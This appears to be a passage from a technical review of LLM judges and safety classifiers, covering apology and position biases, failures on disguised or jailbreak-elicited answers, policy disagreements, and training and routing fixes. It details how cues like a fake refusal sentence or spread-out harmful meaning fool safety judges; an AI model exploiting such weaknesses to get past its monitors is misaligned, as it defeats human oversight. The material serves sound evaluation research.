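When the reward also required reasons that matched the experts', rationale consistency rose to 0.37. The 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. Some errors must therefore come from how a judge has learned to compare answers rather than from a fixed limit on the problems it can solve. However, the judge trained with reasons received more information from each example, which may explain part of the gain.

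*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge's reason for its choice in the score. Each of the 652 test items has two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one reply. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed reply and names the type of flaw from a list of seven. The weakest judges tended to default to "evasion", choosing it about 42 percentage points too often, while the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was within 2 points of the true share for every type. The weak judges seem to detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. But dropping the flaw type from the score hardly changed the ranking, so the judges that were best at naming the flaw were mostly also the best at locating it.

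In some of these conversations, the flaw was in the presentation. In one, both replies contain the same three corrections, but the worse one puts the main point after a technical detail. Disorganisation was among the hardest flaws to catch, and a judge trained to ignore presentation altogether could lose the ability to notice it.

### Does length still matter?

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the 21 judges they tested. They measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses, where 1 means that verdicts follow length perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. No judge exceeded 0.011 on MT-Bench. They recommend that testers stop prioritizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts.

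The correlations are surprisingly small. Even an unbiased judge would show some correlation with length if better answers tended to be longer, which seems likely when a strong chatbot is compared with a weak one. Chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 on a test of this size. Showing each pair in both orders may have cancelled part of the effect, in which case the measure understates the bias.

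Even if the finding is correct, it is compatible with RM-Bench's results. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt on preference pairs and measured length, not headings or bold type. They tested no reward models, which did badly on the hard pairs in 2024. An overall correlation can also be tiny when style determines the verdict only on pairs where a judge can't tell which answer is right.

The scores from Cao and colleagues support that last possibility. The ten judges that scored at least 80% on JudgeBench averaged 78.7% on the hard RM-Bench pairs, while the other eleven averaged 52.7%. Judges that are better at recognising correct solutions are evidently much harder to mislead with formatting. But two judges that are about equally weak at recognising correct solutions can still differ greatly in how far they follow style. Mistral Small and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1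 scored 61.7% and 58.4% on JudgeBench, but 29.7% and 64.3% on the hard RM-Bench pairs.

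## Why safety verdicts go wrong

A judge may get a safety pair wrong because it follows a surface cue, such as an apology, or because the text is unlike anything its developers tested it on. It may also understand both answers but apply a different standard from the people who wrote the labels. With a maths pair, a tester can show the judge the correct answer and see whether its mistakes disappear, but a safety pair has no such answer, so finding the cause takes other tests. These causes need different remedies. If the judge and the labellers disagree about whether a chatbot should estimate a stranger's credit score, for example, training the judge on more refusals won't settle the question.

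### Apologies and other surface cues

Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges for this bias on 2,303 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs answered prompts about child sexual abuse, and the rest answered prompts about sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had marked the safer answer in each pair, and the judges could choose either answer or a tie.

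The first experiment paired each answer with a copy that contained one added cue. The apology cue was the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", placed before the full original answer. In one example, the answer is a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and all of the tweets remain after the apology. Neither version is safer, so the right verdict is a tie. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the original's share of wins from the share won by the copy with the apology.

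The second experiment was closer to normal use. It compared answers from two different models, then added the cue to all of one model's answers and measured the change in that model's win rate. The table gives the results for seven of the judges in percentage points, and each judge's agreement with the annotators in percent. In the position column, a plus sign means the judge favoured the first answer and a minus sign the second.

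| Judge | Apology, identical answers | Apology, realistic pairs | Position, realistic pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62 |

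A net lead of 97 points means that GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy at least 97% of the time, although it could have declared a tie. Using identical answers exaggerates the effect, because even a slight bias toward apologies decides the verdict when nothing else differs. In realistic pairs, the largest shift was 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models that are close in safety.

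Position mattered more than the apology for seven of the 11 judges. The other cues had less effect. Making the same answer wordier or ending it with an offer of more help moved win rates by about two points at most, while adding an invented source lowered them by up to eight.

The added sentence both apologizes and refuses, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected the judges' verdicts. Command R, which favored answers without the sentence, may have penalized the contradiction between a claimed refusal and the full answer that follows it.

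### Why agreement with people did not predict robustness

Across the 11 judges, the correlation between agreement with the annotators and the size of the apology effect in realistic pairs was only about 0.15. For example, Command R Plus agreed with the annotators less often than GPT-4 Turbo did but hardly reacted to the apology.

Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs only the safer answer contains an apology, and in the other 20 neither answer does. A judge that always picks the answer with an apology, and flips a coin when both or neither have one, will be right on the 80 pairs and half of the other 20, for an accuracy of 90%. Another judge might read both answers for harm and also score 90%. Adding an apology to the less safe answer in every pair lowers the first judge's accuracy to 40%, because it must now flip a coin on the 80 pairs and gets the other 20 wrong. The second judge still scores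 90%. Accuracy on the original pairs did not reveal this difference because whenever an apology appeared, it was in the safer answer.

The agreement figures are also flawed because the judges and annotators had different instructions for equally safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's prompt told the judges to call a tie, but the annotators' instructions encouraged them to pick the better-written answer. A judge that followed its prompt would therefore agree with the annotators less often on these pairs, which may partly explain why no judge exceeded 71% agreement.

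All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the apology test on newer ones. The apology cue may also be going out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that about half of the models it examined apologised little or not at all. But 90% of refusals were explicit, so judges may now be more likely to use a flat "I can't help with that" as a shortcut. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 still showed position bias.

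### Text unlike the validation data

Developers usually validate a safety judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on answers from other models and under other conditions. The study collected answers from four open models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. Some answers responded to the plain request, and others to a version designed to get past the model's safety training.

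The automatic judge StrongREJECT flagged answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of them from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) scored 3 or more, so by the human standard StrongREJECT was wrong about the other 78%.

Four other judges, all built to judge safety, then classified a selection of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. Their accuracy averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing, and it depended on which model had written the answer. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's judge scored 45% when the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when they came from Gemma 3 27B.

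The judges also shared many of their errors. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on only 17% of the answers that all the other judges misclassified. For some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same verdict, and it contradicted the human labels. Agreement among safety judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

These scores come from an unusually hard selection. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the set as harmful, and the plain refusals that any judge would recognise were mostly missing. If 900 of 1,000 answers were obvious refusals and the other 100 looked harmful, a judge that got all the refusals and 55 of the others right would be 95.5% accurate. The same judge could therefore show high agreement in earlier validation studies and perform close to chance in this one. The difficult 100 still matter most when counting how often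 a model gave a harmful answer.

The labels also contribute to wrong verdicts. The human raters counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that counted only usable instructions as harmful would lose points even if it understood every answer correctly.

### From single answers to pairs

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* classified one answer at a time, but the study also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the judge JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers had obtained the answers. Given pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer, JailJudge's scores would therefore have identified the harmful one 48% to 64% of the time.

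Those pairs would mostly contain answers to two different requests. In an ordinary safety pair, both answers respond to the same request, so a judge that is too strict about a whole topic may make the same mistake on both and still rank them correctly. A mistake that affects only one answer will not cancel out, and such a mistake could easily happen when one answer comes from a familiar chatbot and the other from a new model with a different style.

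### Newer safety judges

The four judges in that study were already old when it appeared. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven judges, including the more recent Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on 35,508 answers to Chinese requests that disguised a harmful purpose. Strong language models produced the reference labels, and three experts checked samples of them.

YuFeng-XGuard caught the largest share of unsafe answers, 63.5%, and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe ones. WildGuard flagged only 3.1% of the safe answers but caught just 23.1% of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones, 68.9% versus 43.5%.

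Accuracy overstates how well the other six judges did. They scored between 80% and 84%, but about 80% of the answers were safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have done almost as well.

For the same reason, a judge's accuracy can drop on new text even if the text doesn't confuse it. On the undisguised requests, most judges disagreed with the labels less than 8% of the time in most categories. On the disguised ones, the six judges other than PolyGuard disagreed between 14% and 24% of the time. But fewer than 2% of the answers to undisguised requests were unsafe, compared with about 20% of the answers to disguised ones, so judges that tend to miss harm would make more errors on the disguised requests even if the disguises didn't confuse them.

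The differences between kinds of text are better evidence. When the harmful meaning was spread across an answer rather than stated plainly, each of the seven judges missed at least 73% of the unsafe answers. In another case, a model faithfully translated a sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard called the translation safe, perhaps because the task looked routine. The label was "unsafe", though many people would expect a translator to translate the sentence.

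Alloula and colleagues tested more directly whether unfamiliar text is the problem by giving judges the missing knowledge. They wrote 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, around the end of most judges' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations taken from other prompts made little difference, so the improvement came from the information and not just from the longer prompt. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of them.

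Some judges return no verdict on unfamiliar material. In a small trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked by the provider.

### When judges apply different standards

The remaining cause is a difference between the judge's safety policy and the one behind the labels, which is not always an error. If two reasonable policies disagree on 20% of a test's pairs, a judge that follows one policy perfectly will score 80% against labels that follow the other.

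*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on two groups of requests. Three hundred requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as a hiring recommendation. The other 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini responded to every request, and each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

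The table shows how often two judges gave the same verdict in English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but also works for more than two judges.

| Question about the response | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
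| Does it refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

The judges agreed about the safety of regulated advice no more often than chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable at identifying safety problems in such advice, but the study had no human labels, so it measured disagreement rather than error. Much of the disagreement may come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges called most of them safe. If five judges called every response safe and the sixth called 80% of them unsafe, two judges would agree about 73% of the time on average, almost exactly the observed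 figure.

Haiku's reason is a defensible policy. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on whether the developer wants the chatbot to give financial advice.

The higher agreement on violence has a simple explanation as well. GPT-4o-mini refused most of those requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

Other disagreements in the study were errors under any consistent policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one response safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation, citing missing warnings that the English version also lacked. Judges also disagree more when the distinctions are finer. The two judges in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* agreed much more often on whether a borderline answer was safe than on which of three categories it belonged to.

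### Which kind of refusal is better

Even people who agree that a model should hold back may want different kinds of refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans rated answers to requests that might or might not be innocent, such as one for classic jokes. Each request came with a purpose for participants to imagine, and every participant saw both harmless and malicious purposes. The answers ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. In between were a refusal with reasons and an offer of something related, and partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses.

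Participants liked full compliance best and partial compliance second best. Partial compliance reduced how helpful and satisfying they found the answer by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

The researchers then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of answers. These judges often ranked partial compliance below every other alternative to full compliance, and several ranked flat refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious purpose. They also disagreed on openly harmful requests, where two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the purpose, while the others ranked it lower.

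Most of the judges would score poorly on a test labelled by these users, but some would score well for the same choices on a test whose policy required clear refusals. User preference is a poor standard for safety here because participants liked compliance even when they imagined a malicious purpose. Partial compliance is also questionable because the study defines it as deliberately vague, and under a policy of openness it might be better for the model to admit that it is withholding something.

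In the same results, most reward models switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusal when the prompt stated a malicious purpose for an otherwise harmless request. Their preferences therefore depended on the stated purpose, which counts against the idea that reward models only detect refusals.

### Separating a misreading from a dispute about policy

A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge misunderstood the request or disagreed with the policy. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) divides the judgement into recorded steps. Llama 3.3 70B first answers factual questions about the request and the response, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Fixed rules then turn those answers into a preference. Someone who disputes the result can point to a wrong answer or a rule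 they reject.

Llama described each request twice, once with each of the two answers in view, and its descriptions differed in 291 of 481 pairs. The request was the same both times, so at most one description could be entirely right. Lyu and Rahmani therefore had the model describe each request once, with neither answer in view, and used that description for both answers. This reversed 65 of the 465 labels that remained.

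The study also compared the model's descriptions with those of six people. The model marked 43 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions when most of the people did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the study's rules, a request for instructions on a sensitive subject justifies a refusal, so this error makes the labels too favourable to refusing. When the same model was asked directly for verdicts, it reversed 93 of the 443 labels. This shows how much the labels can depend on the way the question is put, but it is not an error rate, because neither set of labels is known to be right.

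The wording of a policy can also affect verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges classify records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Rewording the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation between runs. Replacing a strict version of the policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

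By these figures, a real change in policy altered at least three times as many verdicts as rewording did, although Weng and colleagues write that judges react to both with comparable strength. Rewording the policy produced no extra verdict changes in GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest judge they tested.

The judges tested by Weng and colleagues followed a new policy much more readily than those tested by Alloula and colleagues, which largely ignored the one they were given. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Weng and colleagues deliberately made half of their main sample ambiguous, and a judge that doesn't lean strongly either way on a case can easily follow the instructions. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to call discussions of self-harm safe, which goes against much of the judges' training.

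### How much of the error is disagreement?

Judges usually see the same harm. In Cao and colleagues' study, they agreed on it 91.5% of the time even when they chose different winners, but they agreed much less often about correctness. This evidence suggests that disputed safety verdicts depend more on how much weight a judge gives to harm, while disputed maths verdicts depend more on whether it can find the mistake.

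The 91.5% is close to the 92.0% raw agreement that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found on violence, and it may reflect similarly obvious cases. Comparing two answers is also easier than deciding whether one is acceptable, because judges with different standards can still agree on which answer is better. Comparison therefore avoids some disputes about where to draw the line, but not disputes about whether to help at all. Two judges may agree that a refusal is less harmful than an answer about lethal drug doses and still disagree about which one a doctor should receive.

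*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that high agreement on harm doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Policy differences probably explain a larger share of the measured error on safety pairs than on correctness pairs, but none of these studies gives a reliable figure for it.

### A short diagnostic procedure

Four checks can identify the likely cause of a judge's errors on a particular set of safety pairs:

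1. Swap the order of the answers. Verdicts that reverse are unreliable whatever the policy, and they should be set aside before the other checks so that position bias doesn't look like something else.
2. Add a neutral apology, such as "Sorry for the slow reply", to the less safe answer in each pair. Then try a sentence that claims to refuse, followed by the same answer. If accuracy on 200 pairs falls from 85% to 70%, about 30 correct verdicts depended on the cue. If only the claimed refusal has this effect, the judge is taking the claim at face value.
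3. Collect fresh answers from the models and in the languages that the judge will actually meet, and have people label a random sample. A sample of answers that another judge has flagged will be too hard. Keep the proportion of refusals and harmful answers close to that of the original test, or the two accuracies won't be comparable. Where the judge fails on an unfamiliar term, explain the term and ask again.
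4. Give the pairs on which the judge and the label still disagree to at least three people, along with the written policy but neither verdict. If they side with the label, the judge has probably made an error, and if they side with the judge, the label is suspect. If they split, the policy doesn't settle the case. Add a sentence to the policy that does, then run the judge again. A verdict that stays the same against the new sentence probably comes from the judge's training.

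## Which changes make judges more accurate

If a judge picks wrong solutions because it can't solve the problem, more reasoning should help on correctness pairs. It should help less on safety pairs where the labels are based on a different policy from the judge's, and giving the judge a written policy should help more. Trying each change therefore also tests an explanation for the judge's errors, as long as the gains on reasoning and safety are measured separately.

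### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Tan and colleagues ran all three on JudgeBench with the same prompt and pairs, so only the amount of reasoning was meant to differ. The scores are percentages under two-order scoring.

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
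| Medium | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| High | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

o3-mini judged 36 more pairs correctly at high reasoning effort than at low. Twenty of them were in the reasoning category, which consists of logic puzzles and similar problems, and seven were in coding. Another seven were in knowledge, but that category is much larger, and going from low to medium effort didn't improve its results. We would expect this pattern if the model uses the extra text to work out the answer, because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while an exam question in law may depend on a fact the model never learned.

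Training a model to reason at length doesn't always make it a better judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason at length on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It scored 71.1% on PPE's correctness pairs, against 65.7% for ordinary Llama, but 46.0% on JudgeBench, against 48.6%. JudgeBench requires the right verdict in both orders of the two responses and PPE in only one, so inconsistent verdicts may have hidden an improvement. The researchers also limited every judge to 4,096 tokens of output, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning.

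### Thinking, worked examples and rubrics

Jayarao and colleagues compared longer reasoning with alternatives that use less or more compute. The table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RewardBench. Accuracy is in percent, and compute is relative to a plain prompt with no reasoning.

| Method | Compute | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
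| Plain prompt | 1.0 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Several plain verdicts combined | 3.0 | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| Seven worked examples | 8.2 | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Written rubric | 1.3 | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reference | 1.4 | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Thinking | 1.8 | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Averaged over the four categories, thinking added 10.5 points for 1.8 times the compute. Seven worked examples added 4.5 points for 8.2 times the compute, because the judge has to read all seven again for every pair. (The compute figure for the reference answer presumably leaves out the cost of running Claude.)

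Thinking mainly helped on reasoning pairs and the rubric mainly helped on safety pairs, which the average doesn't show. Thinking raised accuracy by 19 points on reasoning and 3.5 on safety, while the rubric raised it by 1.5 points on reasoning and 11 on safety. The difference was even sharper for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. Thinking added 21 points on reasoning and almost nothing on safety, while the rubric added 13 points on safety but lowered reasoning accuracy by 2.

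This is good evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes. If carelessness caused both, thinking should have reduced both. Combining several plain verdicts barely reduced either, so random slips can't explain many of the errors.

The rubric would probably improve safety judgments less in ordinary use than it did in these tests. The rubrics spell out what a proper refusal contains, and they penalise answers that hedge or repeat harmful material. But the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each set of pairs, and in ordinary use requests aren't sorted in advance into dangerous ones and harmless ones that sound alarming. The smallest model did worse on safety with a rubric than without. The table suggests that a judge needs both thinking and a rubric, but the published results include no run that combines them.

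Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to answer order and padding. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the judge kept the same verdict after the answers were swapped on 76.4% of reasoning pairs without thinking and 96.4% with it. On safety pairs, the share rose from 88.9% to 93.4%. In another test, a model lengthened the wrong answer with padding, and the judge's consistency rose from 73.9% without thinking to 83.5% with it.

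### Rewarding correct verdicts

Besides being prompted to reason, a judge can be trained to learn which reasoning leads to correct verdicts. Meta trained its J1 family of judges this way. During training, the judge reasons about the same pair several times and gives a verdict each time. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average and makes the better-than-average attempts more likely.

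Suppose the judge makes five attempts at a pair and two are correct. The average reward is 0.4, so training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the other three less likely. If all five are correct, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The reasoning isn't graded, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful check.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge without human preference labels. For 5,000 maths problems, they paired a correct solution with one that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 requests taken from real chatbot conversations, they had a model slightly alter the request and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse one in the pair. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.3 70B and the judge they trained from it.

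| Test | Before training | After training (J1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness average | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE, maths | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| PPE, coding | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| JudgeBench, two orders | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 89.6 | 94.9 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.6 | 91.9 |

Correctness improved but agreement with human preference hardly changed, which again suggests that the two depend on different abilities. The largest gain on PPE was in maths, perhaps because maths problems made up nearly a quarter of the training data.

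The 14-point gain on safety is harder to explain, since the researchers made no special set of safety pairs. An overall score doesn't show whether J1 learned to prefer refusals or to recognise harmless requests. The researchers also used the overall RewardBench score to decide which version of the model to keep, so the two RewardBench gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from the Qwen3 study that better reasoning can't help with safety.

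### Training against position bias

J1 also tested a stricter reward, which the judge earns only if it picks the correct answer in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this reduced reversals on PPE's correctness pairs from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

Its accuracy in a single order didn't improve, however. Averaged over the two orders, it was 58.8% before and 58.3% after. The judge became more consistent but no better at recognising the correct solution, so some of its former reversals became errors in both orders. Consistency is still useful, because a consistent judge gives the same result whichever answer comes first.

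Another version of J1 scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, which removes position bias. At 8 billion parameters, it got 57.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 45.4% for the pairwise judge trained with the stricter reward. Much of this lead arises because random guessing gets a higher accuracy when answers are scored separately. If we count ties as half right and average the pairwise judge's accuracy over both orders, the lead shrinks to about three points on JudgeBench and disappears on PPE.

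One clear advantage of scoring answers separately is that the scores can be averaged. When the 70-billion-parameter version scored each answer 32 times, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE's correctness pairs and from 60.7% to 81.9% on coding. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, which had counted as errors. Taking the majority of 32 pairwise verdicts helped much less, raising the correctness average from 72.9% to 73.7%.

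### Solving first, or writing a rubric first

Chen and colleagues prompt RM-R1, their family of trained reasoning judges, to sort each request into "reasoning" or "chat", which includes safety. For reasoning, the judge must solve the problem itself and then compare both answers with its own solution. For chat, it must write a rubric, weight each item and explain the weights before judging. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Since GRPO compares rewards within a group and rescales them, this should have the same effect as J1's rewards of 1 and 0.

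The researchers added the parts of this recipe one at a time to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| With rubrics and sorting of requests | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
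| Full recipe, with copied reasoning first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

Reinforcement learning provides most of the gain on reasoning. Sorting the requests, so that the judge solves problems instead of writing rubrics for them, adds about two more points. On safety, reinforcement learning adds three points, and rubrics and sorting together add almost two more.

A judge that writes its own rubric can only include the policy it already has. That may be why the model using the full recipe scored 91.9% on safety, while a Qwen3 model an eighth of its size scored 95.3% with rubrics written by people. The two studies used different models and ordered the answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

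The last step began by training the model on about 8,700 examples of good reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the right answer. The researchers started with Claude because they found that o3 was better on hard tasks but favored helpfulness too much over safety. A judge trained on another model's reasoning may also pick up its safety standards.

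Chen and colleagues also trained the same model on all the pairs to give its verdict directly, without reasoning. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench, against 91.4% for the full recipe, so most of the gain on that test needs only more suitable training data. The full recipe had a larger lead on tests with subtler comparisons, scoring 79.1% against 75.4% on RM-Bench and 73.0% against 65.9% on RMB.

A judge can also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Chen and colleagues inspected Skywork's preference data, which many reward models have learned from, and found a group of pairs in which every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that no preferred answer had. The group made up about 30% of the data and was mainly maths and code. A reward model could get all of those pairs right by looking for the marker, without learning anything about maths. The researchers removed the group before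 training. Searching for such cues costs much less than training a larger judge.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority vote of several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 78% of the time:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

If all three make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

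Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels on their safety pairs. One contained the larger model from each of five families, and another contained the smaller models. The third, called "Strong", contained Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus, which they picked themselves. Llama and Claude matched human judgments most often and had opposite position biases. Command R Plus was barely affected by most of the other cues.

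The panels agreed with the human annotators 70% or 71% of the time. This was a clear improvement for the smaller models, which scored 62% to 69% individually. But the panel of larger models only equalled its best member, Llama 3 70B, at 71%. Five judges with independent errors and an average accuracy of about 68% would reach roughly 80%, so these judges probably make many of the same mistakes. The mismatch between the judges' and annotators' instructions may also have lowered the scores.

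The Strong panel was the least sensitive to surface cues, though apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. The choice of members partly explains why. Opposite position biases can cancel in a vote, but none of the three members disliked apologies in the realistic comparisons. When two answers differed only by an added apology, Llama and Claude favoured the apologetic answer by 66 and 46 points. If their other verdicts were ties and the two judges' verdicts were independent, they would still outvote Command R Plus in about 30% of cases. Command R was the only judge in the study that clearly disliked apologies, and it agreed with people only 62% of the time.

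Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the panel using the same pairs on which they then tested it, so it might do worse on new ones. They did not test panels on correctness pairs. ChatEval, a related method in which several language models debate before deciding, scored 34.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as guessing with ties allowed. Weak underlying models, rather than the debate, may explain the low score.

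### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Reasoning judges are slow, and training a chatbot can take a very large number of comparisons. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a small reward model for most comparisons and called DeepSeek-R1 only when the small model's uncertainty was high (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*).

Their reward model differs from the usual kind because it reads both answers together and outputs the difference in quality. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on just 6,766 preference pairs. It can be unsure for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, in which case a stronger judge has little to add, or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data. The routing rule uses only the second kind of uncertainty:

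$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the pair inside the model, $\Sigma$ records which kinds of pairs the training data covered, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The value of $u$ is close to 1 for a familiar pair and rises as the pair gets further from the training data. The reward model judges pairs with $u$ at or below a chosen threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the rest.

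The table shows accuracy in percent at a threshold of 1.3, where 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs and 42.5% of RewardBench pairs went to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, the researchers also sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Who decides | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, safety | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
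| Random pairs to R1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 90.0 |
| All pairs to R1 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 91.1 |

On maths and code, routing by uncertainty clearly beat random routing. It also raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 44.9% to 65.3%. Routing could gain little on safety, because DeepSeek-R1 was only one or two points better than the reward model. Random routing even did slightly better on RewardBench's safety pairs. How much a pair differs from the training data seems to help predict maths errors but not safety errors.

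The uncertain pairs also took DeepSeek-R1 longer, which reduces the advantage of routing by uncertainty. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 90.6%. In almost exactly the same time, random routing could send 42.5% of pairs, and it reached 89.1%. Sending every pair took 1,113 seconds and gave 92.3%.

A simpler rule might work just as well. If a developer sent all of RM-Bench's coding pairs and a random two-thirds of its maths pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and left chat and safety to the reward model, the number of calls would be the same as under the uncertainty rule. Based on the published figures, average accuracy would be about 82.5%, against 81.9% for the uncertainty rule. The uncertainty measure may therefore largely reflect the subject of the request. It would be more useful where the weak subjects aren't known in advance.

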